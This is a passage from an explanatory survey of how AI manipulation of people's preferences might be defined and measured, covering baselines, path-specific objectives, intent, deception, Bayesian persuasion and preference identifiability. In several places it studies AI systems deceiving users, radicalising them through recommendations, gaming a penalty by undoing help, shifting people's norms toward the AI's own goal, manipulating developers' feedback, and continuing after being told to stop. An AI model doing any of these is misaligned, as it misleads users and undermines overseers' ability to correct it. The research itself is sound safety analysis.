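Harms's reply to the advertiser problem is to shorten the comparison. He imagines an AI that has a one in 10³⁰ chance each minute of doing nothing for that minute, and otherwise acts normally. The baseline is what the person would value if the AI happened to freeze now. Written as a formula, the charge at step t is

D( P(Vₜ | π), P(Vₜ | π, but with no action at step t) )

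An assistant could then build the filter when asked. Freezing the assistant for one minute during the work would hardly affect the person's values, and the finished filter keeps working even while the assistant is frozen. Over a year, the person's values may end up far from where the adverts would have taken them, but no single minute accounts for much of the difference. The reply works less well if the assistant has to stop each advert itself. If it is frozen when an advert arrives, the advert gets through, and if the advert works at once, the charge is 0.3 again.

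Research on side effects, which aims to stop agents from making changes their task doesn't require, is another reason to use the short comparison. Relative reachability, one measure from that field, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be under a baseline. Attainable utility preservation, another measure, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Both need a baseline, and a long-run inaction baseline has a known fault called offsetting, in which the agent does its job and then undoes the good it has done.

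For example, a man asks an assistant to help him stop gambling. The probability that he still wants to gamble at the end of the year is 0.8 without help and 0.3 with it. The assistant earns 1 point if he gets through a month without a bet, which he does only with its help. It loses points equal to the difference between the probability that he wants to gamble at the end of the year and the 0.8 it would have been under inaction. If the assistant helps him and stops there, it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it helps him through the month and then revives the urge, the probability returns to 0.8, so it loses nothing and scores 1.

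A one-step baseline reverses that ranking. Suppose for simplicity that each change happens in a single step. Helping lowers the score by 0.5, and reviving the urge lowers it by another 0.5, because he would stay as he was if the assistant stopped acting at that point. Helping and then undoing the help scores 0, while helping alone still scores 0.5.

Harms's suggested similarity function barely penalizes slow influence. Suppose the assistant's own goal is for the person to choose plan B, and it lowers the chance of plan A from 0.5 to 0.2 in 300 steps of 0.001. If developers penalize each shift by its size and add up the penalties, the total is 0.3, the same as for a single large push. With Harms's function, a single push from 0.5 to 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.19 and a similarity of 0.82. Each of the 300 small steps has a divergence of at most about 0.000003, and multiplying all 300 similarities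 together still gives about 0.999. The divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so splitting a push into 300 parts makes the total almost 300 times smaller.

Developers could avoid this by adding up plain distances, but a tutor who talks to a pupil every day for ten years would then accumulate an enormous penalty. Delayed effects can also escape measurement. If the assistant sends a message today that will change the person's wants next month, comparing today's wants will show no influence. Comparing next month's wants doesn't necessarily help either, because an assistant that froze for one minute might send the same message a minute later. The person would then end up with the same wants either way, and the measured influence would be close to zero.

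### A policy that the developer trusts

For some systems, doing nothing is hardly an option. A recommender system that does nothing shows an empty page. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, instead compare a recommender's effect with changes in preference that the developer considers safe. They describe a user's preferences at step t by a list of numbers uₜ and the item the user picks by another list xₜ. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the user's engagement with the item, xₜ·uₜ. The distance from safe preferences is

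D = Σ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

One measure of an AI's influence is how much more engaging users find their choices than they would have if their preferences had developed safely. The difference is large for someone whom a recommender has turned into a fan of conspiracy videos, because they now love videos that they would dislike in the safe case.

The paper tries two kinds of safe preferences. The first is whatever the user preferred at the start, which its authors call very crude, since people's preferences change anyway and nobody wants a system that works to keep them fixed. The second is what the user would come to prefer if a recommender showed them items at random. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use a person who could see all the available content and take it all in, but no such person exists to provide data. (The natural-shifts objective discussed earlier follows a similar idea.)

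The training objective adds these two evaluations to ordinary engagement:

E[ xₜ·uₜ + ν₁ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂ xₜ·uₜʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ ]

The experiments used simulated users and set both weights, ν₁ and ν₂, to 1. The table gives the total engagement with the items users chose, evaluated under each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
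|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement from the users whose preferences it had shaped, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by their original preferences. Adding the penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and kept preferences much closer to both baselines. A real developer cannot observe users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. Using the model's estimates, the recommender without a penalty got a combined score of 8.91 instead of the correct 6.33, but the penalised one still scored well above it.

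These results show that an agent can optimise against a chosen baseline, at least in a simulation built so that manipulation would be rewarded, but not that the baseline was right. The simulated users' preferences also drifted under random recommendations, in the opposite direction from where the long-horizon recommender pushed them. What a random recommender shows also depends on the available content. If sellers of plan B produce four-fifths of the content about insurance, it shows mostly their material, and the resulting preferences count as natural.

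### Why no presentation is neutral

An assistant that presents two insurance plans must list one of them first. Suppose people choose plan A with probability 0.6 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Any list puts the plans in some order, so there is no neutral presentation against which to measure the assistant's influence. Behavioural economists call the design of such presentations choice architecture. The same argument applies to default options, headings and the amount of detail given to each plan.

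Tossing a coin for the order brings the average back to 0.5, which is fair to the two insurers, but each person still reads the list in one order or the other. With 50 plans, a random order would also make the list much less useful, because people ask an assistant partly so that it will put the suitable plans at the top. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem either, because the person will probably turn to a comparison website, where somebody else has chosen the order.

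The argument shows that the scale of influence has no natural zero, but some presentations can still be worse than others. If the order of the list changes the likelihood of a choice by one percentage point and a frightening story changes it by forty, the exact position of the zero hardly matters. It matters more when a developer sets a strict limit on influence or ranks avoiding it above everything else, as in the priority order discussed earlier. For example, an assistant that must have no influence at all cannot present the list in any order.

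### Blocking the path through a person's wants

Instead of charging an agent for the changes it causes, a developer can try to make sure that it gains nothing from them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the state of the world into an ordinary part S and a "delicate" part Z. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and a user's preferences are their main example. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the agent's action to S and Z and from both of these to the reward. The method removes the arrows through which the action can affect Z, directly or by way of S. The agent then chooses the action a with the highest value of

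E[ reward if the agent takes a, but Z develops as it would under the default action ā ]

The formula still contains a baseline, ā. Farquhar and colleagues consider three ways to supply the values of Z. The developer can simulate a trusted policy, write a rule for how Z usually develops, or hold Z at its present value. Their framework also covers some earlier proposals, including the counterfactual learning process of Armstrong and colleagues.

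In a toy example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed where they were, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. This objective would give the agent no reason to pull the person out, even if it could.

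The advertiser case comes out similarly. Suppose the assistant earns 1 point if the person chooses plan A, and the default is to do nothing. The calculation then uses the wants the person would have after seeing the advert, so the chance of choosing A is 0.2 whether or not the assistant blocks the advert. Unlike Harms's penalty, this objective doesn't punish the assistant for defending the person, but it doesn't reward it for doing so either. A developer could add a reward for blocking adverts, because a filter is not part of anyone's wants. The objective seems harder to repair for an assistant whose job is to explain things. Byrnes doubts that an AI can successfully explain something new and unintuitive if it doesn't care whether the listener ends up understanding it.

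Removing an agent's incentive to influence users also leaves the influence it has as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Preferences still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary training and with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed them. The method is safe only if Z is "stable", meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. The content that most interests a user might also radicalise them, as Farquhar and colleagues note, in which case a recommender could radicalise people just by predicting their interests accurately.

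Experiments alone also can't generally identify the quantity in the formula when effects unfold over more than one step. The quantity combines what happens after one action with what the person would have wanted after another, and no person goes through both. A developer can calculate it in a simulator, and further assumptions can sometimes put bounds on it, but outside a simulator the developer has to rely on a model of how the person would have changed.

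### What the person would conclude after ideal reflection

The remaining candidate replaces the AI's alternative behaviour with an ideal version of the person. Let v* be what they would conclude given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Byrnes considers the rule that an AI gives counsel if it moves the person towards v* and manipulates them if it moves them away. As a formula, with V for the person's present view,

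change = D(V after, v*) − D(V before, v*)

and a negative number means counsel. This answers both objections to Harms's penalty. A philosophy course is acceptable if it brings the student closer to what they would eventually have thought anyway. If the person would choose plan A on reflection, keeping out an advert for plan B brings them closer to v* than letting it in.

But the formula depends only on what the person ends up choosing. If v* is plan A in the insurance example, the one-sided account counts as better advice than the balanced one because it makes plan A more likely, and a message that frightened the person into choosing plan A would count as even better.

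Byrnes also questions whether reflection has a well-defined result, since a person given infinite time might go mad. He asks what fraction of people it would lead to true beliefs. And he has no idea how to train the kind of AI he works on to care about something so abstract.

The result might also depend on the order in which the person meets new experiences. A commenter on Byrnes's essay gives the example of someone working out how much moral weight to give cats and dogs. The first experience moves them 1/2 towards cats or dogs, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. If an experience that favours cats comes before one that favours dogs, they end up 1/4 closer to cats, and if the order is reversed, 1/4 closer to dogs. An AI that chooses the order can therefore choose the person's conclusion, even if it shows them every experience.

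The commenter describes a possible fix, which he attributes with low confidence to researchers at the Alignment Research Center. The AI would consider the future selves each of its possible actions might produce, and would act only if those selves, taken together, approved. If the experiences favouring cats and dogs are evenly matched, the selves spread evenly around the person's present view, and most ways of combining them leave that view unchanged. But suppose one powerful experience would move the person by 1 towards cats, and nothing comparable exists for dogs. Weighting the selves with and without that experience equally gives a shift of about 0.5, and any other weighting gives a different answer. The developer must therefore choose a baseline over the AI's possible actions, which is close to the choice that ideal reflection was supposed to avoid.

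The proposal might still work well enough in practice. The commenter expects bad results if people rely on it all the way to extremely intelligent systems, but thinks they could hand over to a trustworthy AI before then. Until then, the ideal version of the person and the real one can disagree. Byrnes asks whether an AI built on this baseline would be corrigible today. There is reason to doubt it, because if the person tells the AI to stop and it predicts that they would have said "continue" after enough thought, it has a reason to carry on.

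## Can a definition separate manipulation from good advice?

Good advice and manipulation can move a person equally far from any baseline, so a definition that separates them has to use other facts, such as why the AI acted or whether the person knew what it was doing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that earlier definitions depend on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It offers these as possible parts of a definition and describes problems with all of them.

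### Incentive

An AI has an incentive to change a person if the change would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers make this precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and which marks the agent's decisions and its reward. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through X, to its reward. For the insurance assistant, one such path is

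message → person's beliefs → choice of plan → reward

so the assistant has an incentive to change the person's beliefs. This is a weaker condition than the influence incentive discussed earlier, because a path can exist even if the best policy leaves the person alone.

The criterion wrongly includes a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn. The program earns its reward by changing pupils' beliefs, which it must do to be useful. The criterion misses a language model that imitates manipulative passages in its training data, because its training didn't depend on how the text affects readers. It also can't distinguish between messages that come from the same diagram, such as the balanced and one-sided accounts of the insurance plans. Carroll and colleagues still think developers should pay attention to incentives, because they expect incentives to cause a significant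 share of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice.

### Intent

An agent may never act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training to discover the opportunity. Many definitions therefore also require intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that applies to software. Under this definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been certain to cause the same outcome.

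For example, Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intended them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would not light the fire, so he intended to get the money. But if the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

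The full definition has two refinements. First, an agent can act for several reasons when none would be enough alone, so a set of outcomes can count as intended together if no smaller set would be enough. Second, the definition applies case by case. A spy who signals the position of a minefield intends the enemy's submarines to go east only when the mines are in the east. If the signal is lost and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intend that outcome.

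In the insurance example, suppose the assistant sends the balanced account, which gives a 0.7 chance that the person chooses plan A. If silence were certain to lead to plan A, silence would score 1 and the assistant would have no reason to send anything. So it intended the person to choose plan A, and the same is true of an assistant that sends the one-sided account. Defining manipulation as intent to affect the choice therefore wrongly includes the honest adviser.

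Intent to cause a false belief is more useful. The one-sided account, which creates a false belief about plan A, scores 0.9. Suppose the balanced account were certain to create that belief too. If this raised its score from 0.7 to 0.9, the false belief would explain the one-sided account's higher score, and the assistant intended it. If the score stayed at 0.7, the false belief was a by-product of something else in the one-sided account, such as its enthusiasm. The definition can therefore classify two assistants differently even when they send the same words.

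A definition can still fail to separate manipulation from good advice. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that gets a reward of 1 if the user watches what it shows and 0 otherwise. The user prefers comedy or drama, with equal probability, and watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. A "helpful" policy always matches the preference, and a "manipulative" one always shows addictive content. Both are optimal, and both intend the same outcome, that the user watches. Their rewards differ only with a user who isn't tempted by addictive content, for whom the helpful policy still gets 1 and the manipulative one gets 0.

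A definition based on intent also misses harmful side effects. A recommender that radicalises people as a by-product of predicting their interests is like Bob with the car. Some accounts of manipulation between humans avoid this gap with a weaker requirement. According to Carroll and colleagues, one requires only that the manipulator intends to achieve an aim and is reckless about how. That brings back the difficulty of saying which means are acceptable.

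Intent is also hard to measure, because the definition depends on what the agent believes and values, and developers often cannot read these from a trained model. Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version, in which an observer changes the environment and watches how the agent adapts. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility, but a real language model may meet neither condition.

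### Deception without mind-reading

Deception is the part of manipulation with the clearest formal definition. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a causal version that refers only to behaviour. In this version, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the statement was false. A sender deceives a target about a statement if three conditions hold:

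- the sender intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target believes the statement, and it is false;
- the sender does not believe it.

One example is a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and the target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller can defend or retreat. It earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The target cannot see the type, so it attacks only if the signaller retreats.

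A weak signaller earns 1 if it honestly retreats, because the target attacks, and 2 if it defends, because the target does not. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and earn 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The target behaves as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, so it falsely believes the signaller is strong. All three conditions hold, and checking them required only the players' choices and payoffs.

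The definition misses the frightening message from the insurance example, because that message creates no false belief. The definition may also include too much, because its first condition concerns the target's decision and not the false belief. Suppose the person already believes, wrongly, that plan A covers dental work, and this affects their choice. An assistant that knows the belief is false and persuades them with a balanced account of other features meets all three conditions. Some people would call its silence about dental work deceptive, but the assistant did not create the mistake.

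The path-specific objectives described earlier would also prevent deception, but Sahbane and colleagues point out that an agent trained with them will not try to teach, persuade or coordinate with the person either.

### Covertness and harm

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't.

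They give no formula for covertness, and the available ways to estimate it are weak. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed a system's influence, but people may be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers can also check how well people understand the system, but by that standard almost everything a modern AI does is covert, including an honest search for cheap flights.

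The criterion misses manipulation that happens in the open. If an assistant tells a man every evening that it will be lonely if he logs off, he may know exactly what it is doing and still stay. He doesn't accept the influence, but he isn't coerced either. Under the definition of coercion that Carroll and colleagues cite, the coercer leaves the target only one acceptable option, and this man could still log off.

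Recent papers still define manipulation differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) defines it as covertly exploiting someone's reasoning, whereas *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that it is often covert. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* bases its definition on deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason.

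Harm has a simple formal version. An action harms a person overall if they would have been better off without it:

harm = welfare without the action − welfare with the action

This criterion needs both a baseline and a decision about whose evaluation counts as welfare, so it has the problems described in the two previous sections. It also wrongly counts harmful honesty as manipulation. For example, a woman who asks for a frank opinion of her novel, and gives up writing when she hears it, may be worse off for years. The criterion misses the one-sided account of insurance plans, which misleads people into choosing the plan that is better for them. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar case in which changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, because people rarely make the effort to change a default. Some call that beneficial manipulation, and others say it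 does harm simply by getting around people's judgement.

The table applies the criteria to three messages, assuming that the assistant openly recommends plan A and that plan A is better for the person.

| Message | Incentive to change beliefs | Intends the choice of A | Covert | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced account | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One-sided account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
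| Frightening true account | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

If a definition required all four criteria, none of these messages would be manipulative, and if it required only one, all of them would be. Covertness is the only criterion that separates the balanced account from the other two, and the only one without a formula.

### A truthful prosecutor and a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that one person can steer another who reasons perfectly and hears only the truth. If we define manipulation as damaging a person's reasoning, this steering doesn't count as manipulation.

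In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty. A judge earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and is assumed to convict.) A prosecutor earns 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and he must by law report the full results. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and that he wants a conviction.

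If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. But he could also choose an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and a share x of the innocent ones. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a flagged defendant is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7x is at most 0.3, so x can be as high as 3/7. The investigation then flags 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all defendants. The judge convicts 60% of them, although she knows only 30% are guilty.

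No investigation could produce a higher share of convictions. On average, the probability of guilt that a rational judge assigns after the investigation must equal the 0.3 she assigned before it. She convicts only when that probability is at least 0.5, and in the other cases it cannot be below 0. So 0.5 times the share of convictions can be at most 0.3, which means the share can be at most 0.6.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She correctly convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty and correctly acquits four-sevenths of the 70% who are innocent, which is another 40% of all defendants. She is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. A perfect investigation would have made her right every time.

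The prosecutor told no lies, hid no results and did not conceal his motive. The judge is no worse off than she would have been without an investigation, but the innocent people she convicts are worse off. It is debatable whether the prosecutor manipulated her, but he clearly determined much of the outcome.

An insurance broker could do the same with a questionnaire. Suppose plan A suits 30% of customers, and customers buy it if they think there is at least an even chance that it suits them. If the questionnaire recommends plan A to everyone it suits and to 3/7 of everyone else, 60% of all customers will buy it, even if the broker publishes the error rate.

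The result depends on the prosecutor being able to commit to an investigation that the judge understands, and on the judge having no evidence of her own. It also depends on how the judge's decision responds to evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains whenever the listener would not already do what the sender wants and a small change in belief would not change the listener's action. If the prosecutor earned points for just verdicts instead of convictions, he would do best to reveal everything. But partly aligning the two sides' preferences can reduce how much information the sender provides.

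An objective that penalises false statements would therefore not prevent the prosecutor's method. A developer would have to regulate which evidence the AI looks for and selects. Requiring the AI to present all the evidence would work in the courtroom example, but a real person cannot read everything about 50 insurance plans, and leaving things out is part of an adviser's job.

### Does the distinction depend on free will?

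In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that manipulation is so hard to separate from good advice because people think of a person's will as something that causes actions but has no causes of its own. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, people trace the event back to Bob's will and treat the person who pressed it as his instrument. On this view, a person is manipulated when their action seems to come from their own will but really began in someone else's.

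But people's wants, including the ones they are proudest of, all have earlier causes, such as hunger, upbringing and past conversations. Byrnes argues that the better an observer can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether an action really came from that person. He therefore worries that a highly capable AI would come to see people as one more system that responds to interventions, and that the idea of not manipulating them would then have no clear place in its model of the world.

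Byrnes adds that people often call an influence "counsel" if they like the result and "manipulation" if they don't. Humans who learn how to change other people's desires usually use that skill and think of it as inspiration or leadership. Byrnes expects that an AI with a strong goal of its own and a separate wish not to manipulate could do the same. It might gradually shift people's norms towards its goal and consider each step helpful advice.

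An incoherent intuition can still point to something that has a good definition. Everyday ideas about physics, for example, are wrong in places, but many roughly match concepts in real physics. Byrnes accepts this, and bases his doubt on both the argument about free will and his survey of the alternatives. One commenter replied that deception doesn't require a mysterious will. In the commenter's account, one party with its own preferences says something false or partial that predictably gives another party a false belief, and the second party then acts in a way that serves the first. The causal definition of deception turns much the same idea into formal conditions.

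Byrnes's argument is therefore weaker when an assistant causes false beliefs than when it changes what someone wants. If an assistant makes someone care more about private hospital rooms, the new want may not involve any factual error. The person still acts on their own wants, and saying that these wants are not really theirs seems to require the idea of a will that Byrnes rejects.

### Can a good teacher be indifferent to what people conclude?

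One natural rule is that an AI should give people relevant information without trying to lead them to a particular conclusion. People might change their minds, but the AI would not have chosen its words to change them. Byrnes thinks this rule has considerable merit and matches common intuitions well.

He rejects it because of what good teaching requires. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. A good teacher notices when a student is confused and tries other explanations until the student understands. The teacher is therefore choosing words for their effect on the student's beliefs. Changing those beliefs often changes what the student wants to do, so the teacher is also influencing wants.

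A commenter suggested that the AI should try to get people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, without trying to get them to accept the conclusion. If people understood an argument and still rejected it because of a bias, the AI would not try to get around the bias. This would allow the teacher to keep trying different explanations. But it would not stop a prosecutor who chose which evidence to present, and a developer would still need a way to measure understanding without treating agreement as a sign of it.

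Another commenter proposed checking whether the conclusion depends on the listener. A manipulator who wants to sell plan A tailors the argument so that everyone chooses plan A, whatever they care about. A good adviser might lead someone who wants low premiums to one plan and someone who wants private rooms to the other. Applying this test requires comparing the adviser's behaviour across listeners, so a single conversation is not enough. But a geometry teacher also leads every student to the same theorem. The commenter acknowledged that good advice should sometimes lead people to the same answer, so the test would need to separate questions of fact from questions of taste.

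Sincerity does not separate manipulation from good advice either. As a third commenter pointed out, someone who honestly believes a conspiracy theory may work as hard as the good teacher to help others understand it, and may feel the same while doing so.

### Attempts to rescue the distinction

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that some robust notion of non-manipulation probably exists, because intelligence seems to need one. A capable mind solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subgoal could improve its results by taking over the parts working on others, it would wreck the larger plan. Any mind that works this way must therefore have a way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth suspects that many kinds of mind would arrive at the same natural solution, though he admits that his argument doesn't show what it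 is.

Byrnes replied with the example of someone who needs a wool sweater dry in ten minutes to look nice that evening. They wouldn't put it in a hot dryer and ignore the shrinkage, because they still have the larger goal of looking nice in the back of their mind. Wentworth answered that people do lose sight of their larger goals when a subgoal absorbs them. Byrnes agreed, but said that people notice the failure later and learn from it.

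Even if Wentworth is right, the solution may not carry over to people and AIs. The parts of one mind serve a larger goal, so there is a basis for settling disputes between them, but a person still working out what they want has no finished goal to use as a basis for settling a dispute with their adviser.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replaces the question of manipulation with one about legitimate changes of belief. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he starts from a formal notion of endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's view of a statement x if learning his probability would make her adopt it:

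P_Alice( x, given that P_Bob(x) is between a and b ) is between a and b

The second person can also be Alice's future self. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that rational people should always endorse their own future opinions. This is too strong, since people forget things and get drunk. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, amends the principle to account for lost information, so that Alice adopts the view her future self would hold if that self also had all of Alice's present evidence. This solves the problem of forgetting, but it applies only if Alice trusts how her future self will respond to evidence, which she has no reason to do when she expects to be drunk.

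Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if people ought to endorse it. This definition can distinguish between messages that have the same effect. Suppose someone learns that an afternoon with an independent broker would leave them 90% sure that plan A is better. They might well adopt that view at once. If they learned instead that an hour of frightening stories would leave them equally sure, they would probably ignore it. The idea also applies to changes in what people want. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't accept the way it would change them.

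Demski warns against building an AI to maximise endorsement, because the option with the highest score would probably exploit some flaw in how people decide what to endorse. He also describes an AI that endorses all of its own future beliefs. If it expects its developers to train it to shut down, it shuts down now, which looks like good behaviour, but it might also manipulate them into giving feedback that approves of the manipulation, since it would trust that feedback too. The AI must therefore trust only legitimate feedback, and Demski expects legitimacy to be as complex as human values. He hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy could work with people to improve it. He notes that ruling out many methods of manipulation but missing a few could easily be catastrophic. Byrnes agrees that "legitimate" describes what people want better than "not manipulative" does, but he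 does not agree that it amounts to a precise definition.

Another commenter defended ordinary ideas about wanting by appealing to control theory. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by reducing the gap between the temperature and its setting. This requires no uncaused will, and it gives a usable meaning to the claim that a person controls something. Byrnes agreed that such definitions can capture much of what people mean. But they describe how a system pursues its setting without specifying who may change it. If someone turns the dial from 18 to 25 degrees, the thermostat controls the temperature as well as before. Byrnes similarly argues that a person whom an AI has brainwashed into an obsession with paperclips may pursue them with great skill, and is still an agent by most formal definitions.

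The earlier proposal to consult many possible future selves has trouble with weights, but it handles this case better. Imagine an advert so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. If an AI asks only the future self who has seen the advert, that person will approve. But suppose the AI has 100 possible actions, only one of which is showing the advert, and it consults the future self that would result from each. The 99 who haven't seen the advert can ask an honest AI what the world would look like after it, and nearly all of them will hate the answer.

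This protects people from any single strong influence, as long as the AI answering their questions is honest. The proposal also lets people exclude future selves who hold crazy beliefs or who came about through a clearly unacceptable process. But someone has to decide which processes are unacceptable, and a definition of manipulation was supposed to provide that judgement.

### Leaving the line to human judgement

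Developers could instead have AI systems learn from people which interactions seem good or bad, which Byrnes describes as abandoning the search for a precise concept. His main worry is again that an AI could gradually shift the norms people use to make those judgements.

A more optimistic commenter suggested telling the AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases. If the AI liked pink ponies, it would have to admit that it kept describing futures in ways that made ponies look appealing, and the user could tell it to stop. Another commenter objected that a user might accept something during a conversation that they would call severe manipulation if they saw it from outside. An AI could search for arguments that would change the user's mind without the user thinking to object. The first commenter replied that an AI that truly wanted to follow the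 instruction would use all its intelligence to avoid such manipulation. They disagree about whether developers can make obedience outweigh the AI's other goals.

It is also unclear when people should make the judgement. Byrnes thinks they should judge in advance, because a brainwashed person is happy afterwards. But some people who agree to therapy or coaching later decide that the therapist or coach manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social media company could do both, by asking users how much time they would like to spend on the site next month and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. They add that some answers would conflict with the company's interests, and that the company would still have to decide which wishes were acceptable to follow.

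Courts already judge manipulation without one agreed definition. According to Carroll and colleagues, the United States requires intent for the offence of manipulating a financial market, but the United Kingdom does not. Most American law on deceptive trade does not require intent, though courts still treat intent as important evidence. Rules against manipulation appear in contract, competition, consumer and employment law, among other areas, which makes a single consistent account hard to build.

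Many of these rules rely on asking how a reasonable person would respond. That works for a poster that everyone sees, but not for a message that a company writes for one person at a particular moment of their day. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies that personalise messages this way produce so many versions that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover what a given customer saw.

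## Can manipulation be measured in tests and in real use?

Manipulation has no agreed definition, and developers may not be able to detect it just by watching how people's choices change when an AI talks to them. A choice depends both on what a person wants and on how well they pursue it, but an observer sees only the choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and bias. If π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation, then a pair (p, R) explains the person whenever

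p(R) = π

Many pairs meet this condition. Suppose someone chooses plan B if the insurance assistant stays silent and plan A if it sends the one-sided account. The table gives three explanations for these choices.

| Explanation | Reward for the plan they choose | Reward for the other plan | How they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Take the plan with the highest reward |
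| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Take the plan with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent, with zero reward | 0 | 0 | B after silence and A after the one-sided account, whatever the rewards |

All three people behave identically, but the first gets what they want in both situations, the second always gets what they least want, and the third wants nothing. Watching for longer would not help an observer tell them apart, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. An interview would not help either, because the person's answers are more behaviour to explain.

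Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. An AI that cannot identify what a person wants therefore risks serving that person very badly. Whatever policy it follows, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest shortfall possible.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that explains a person must be able to reproduce their policy π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of the three explanations in the table adds only a few instructions to that program, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

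Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so the opposite pair predicts the same behaviour, and its program needs only two extra minus signs.

A sensible explanation is probably more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify the size of every bias, for example how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle disputed questions about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex, but they call this a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the true explanation could be a single character.

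### What a changed choice can show

The same paper applies the result to manipulation. Suppose someone who wants low premiums chooses plan B, then reads a frightening message and chooses plan A for its private rooms. At least three explanations fit:

- The person still reasons well but now wants private rooms.
- The message overrode the person's reasoning, but by coincidence they now want private rooms anyway.
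- The person still wants low premiums, and the message overrode their reasoning.

The observer can reject only the idea that neither the person's wants nor their reasoning changed, because the person would then still choose plan B. Even this holds only if the model leaves out new information. If the message also contained a relevant fact, the person may have the same wants and reasoning as before but know more. A changed choice therefore doesn't show by itself whether the message improved the person's judgement or corrupted it.

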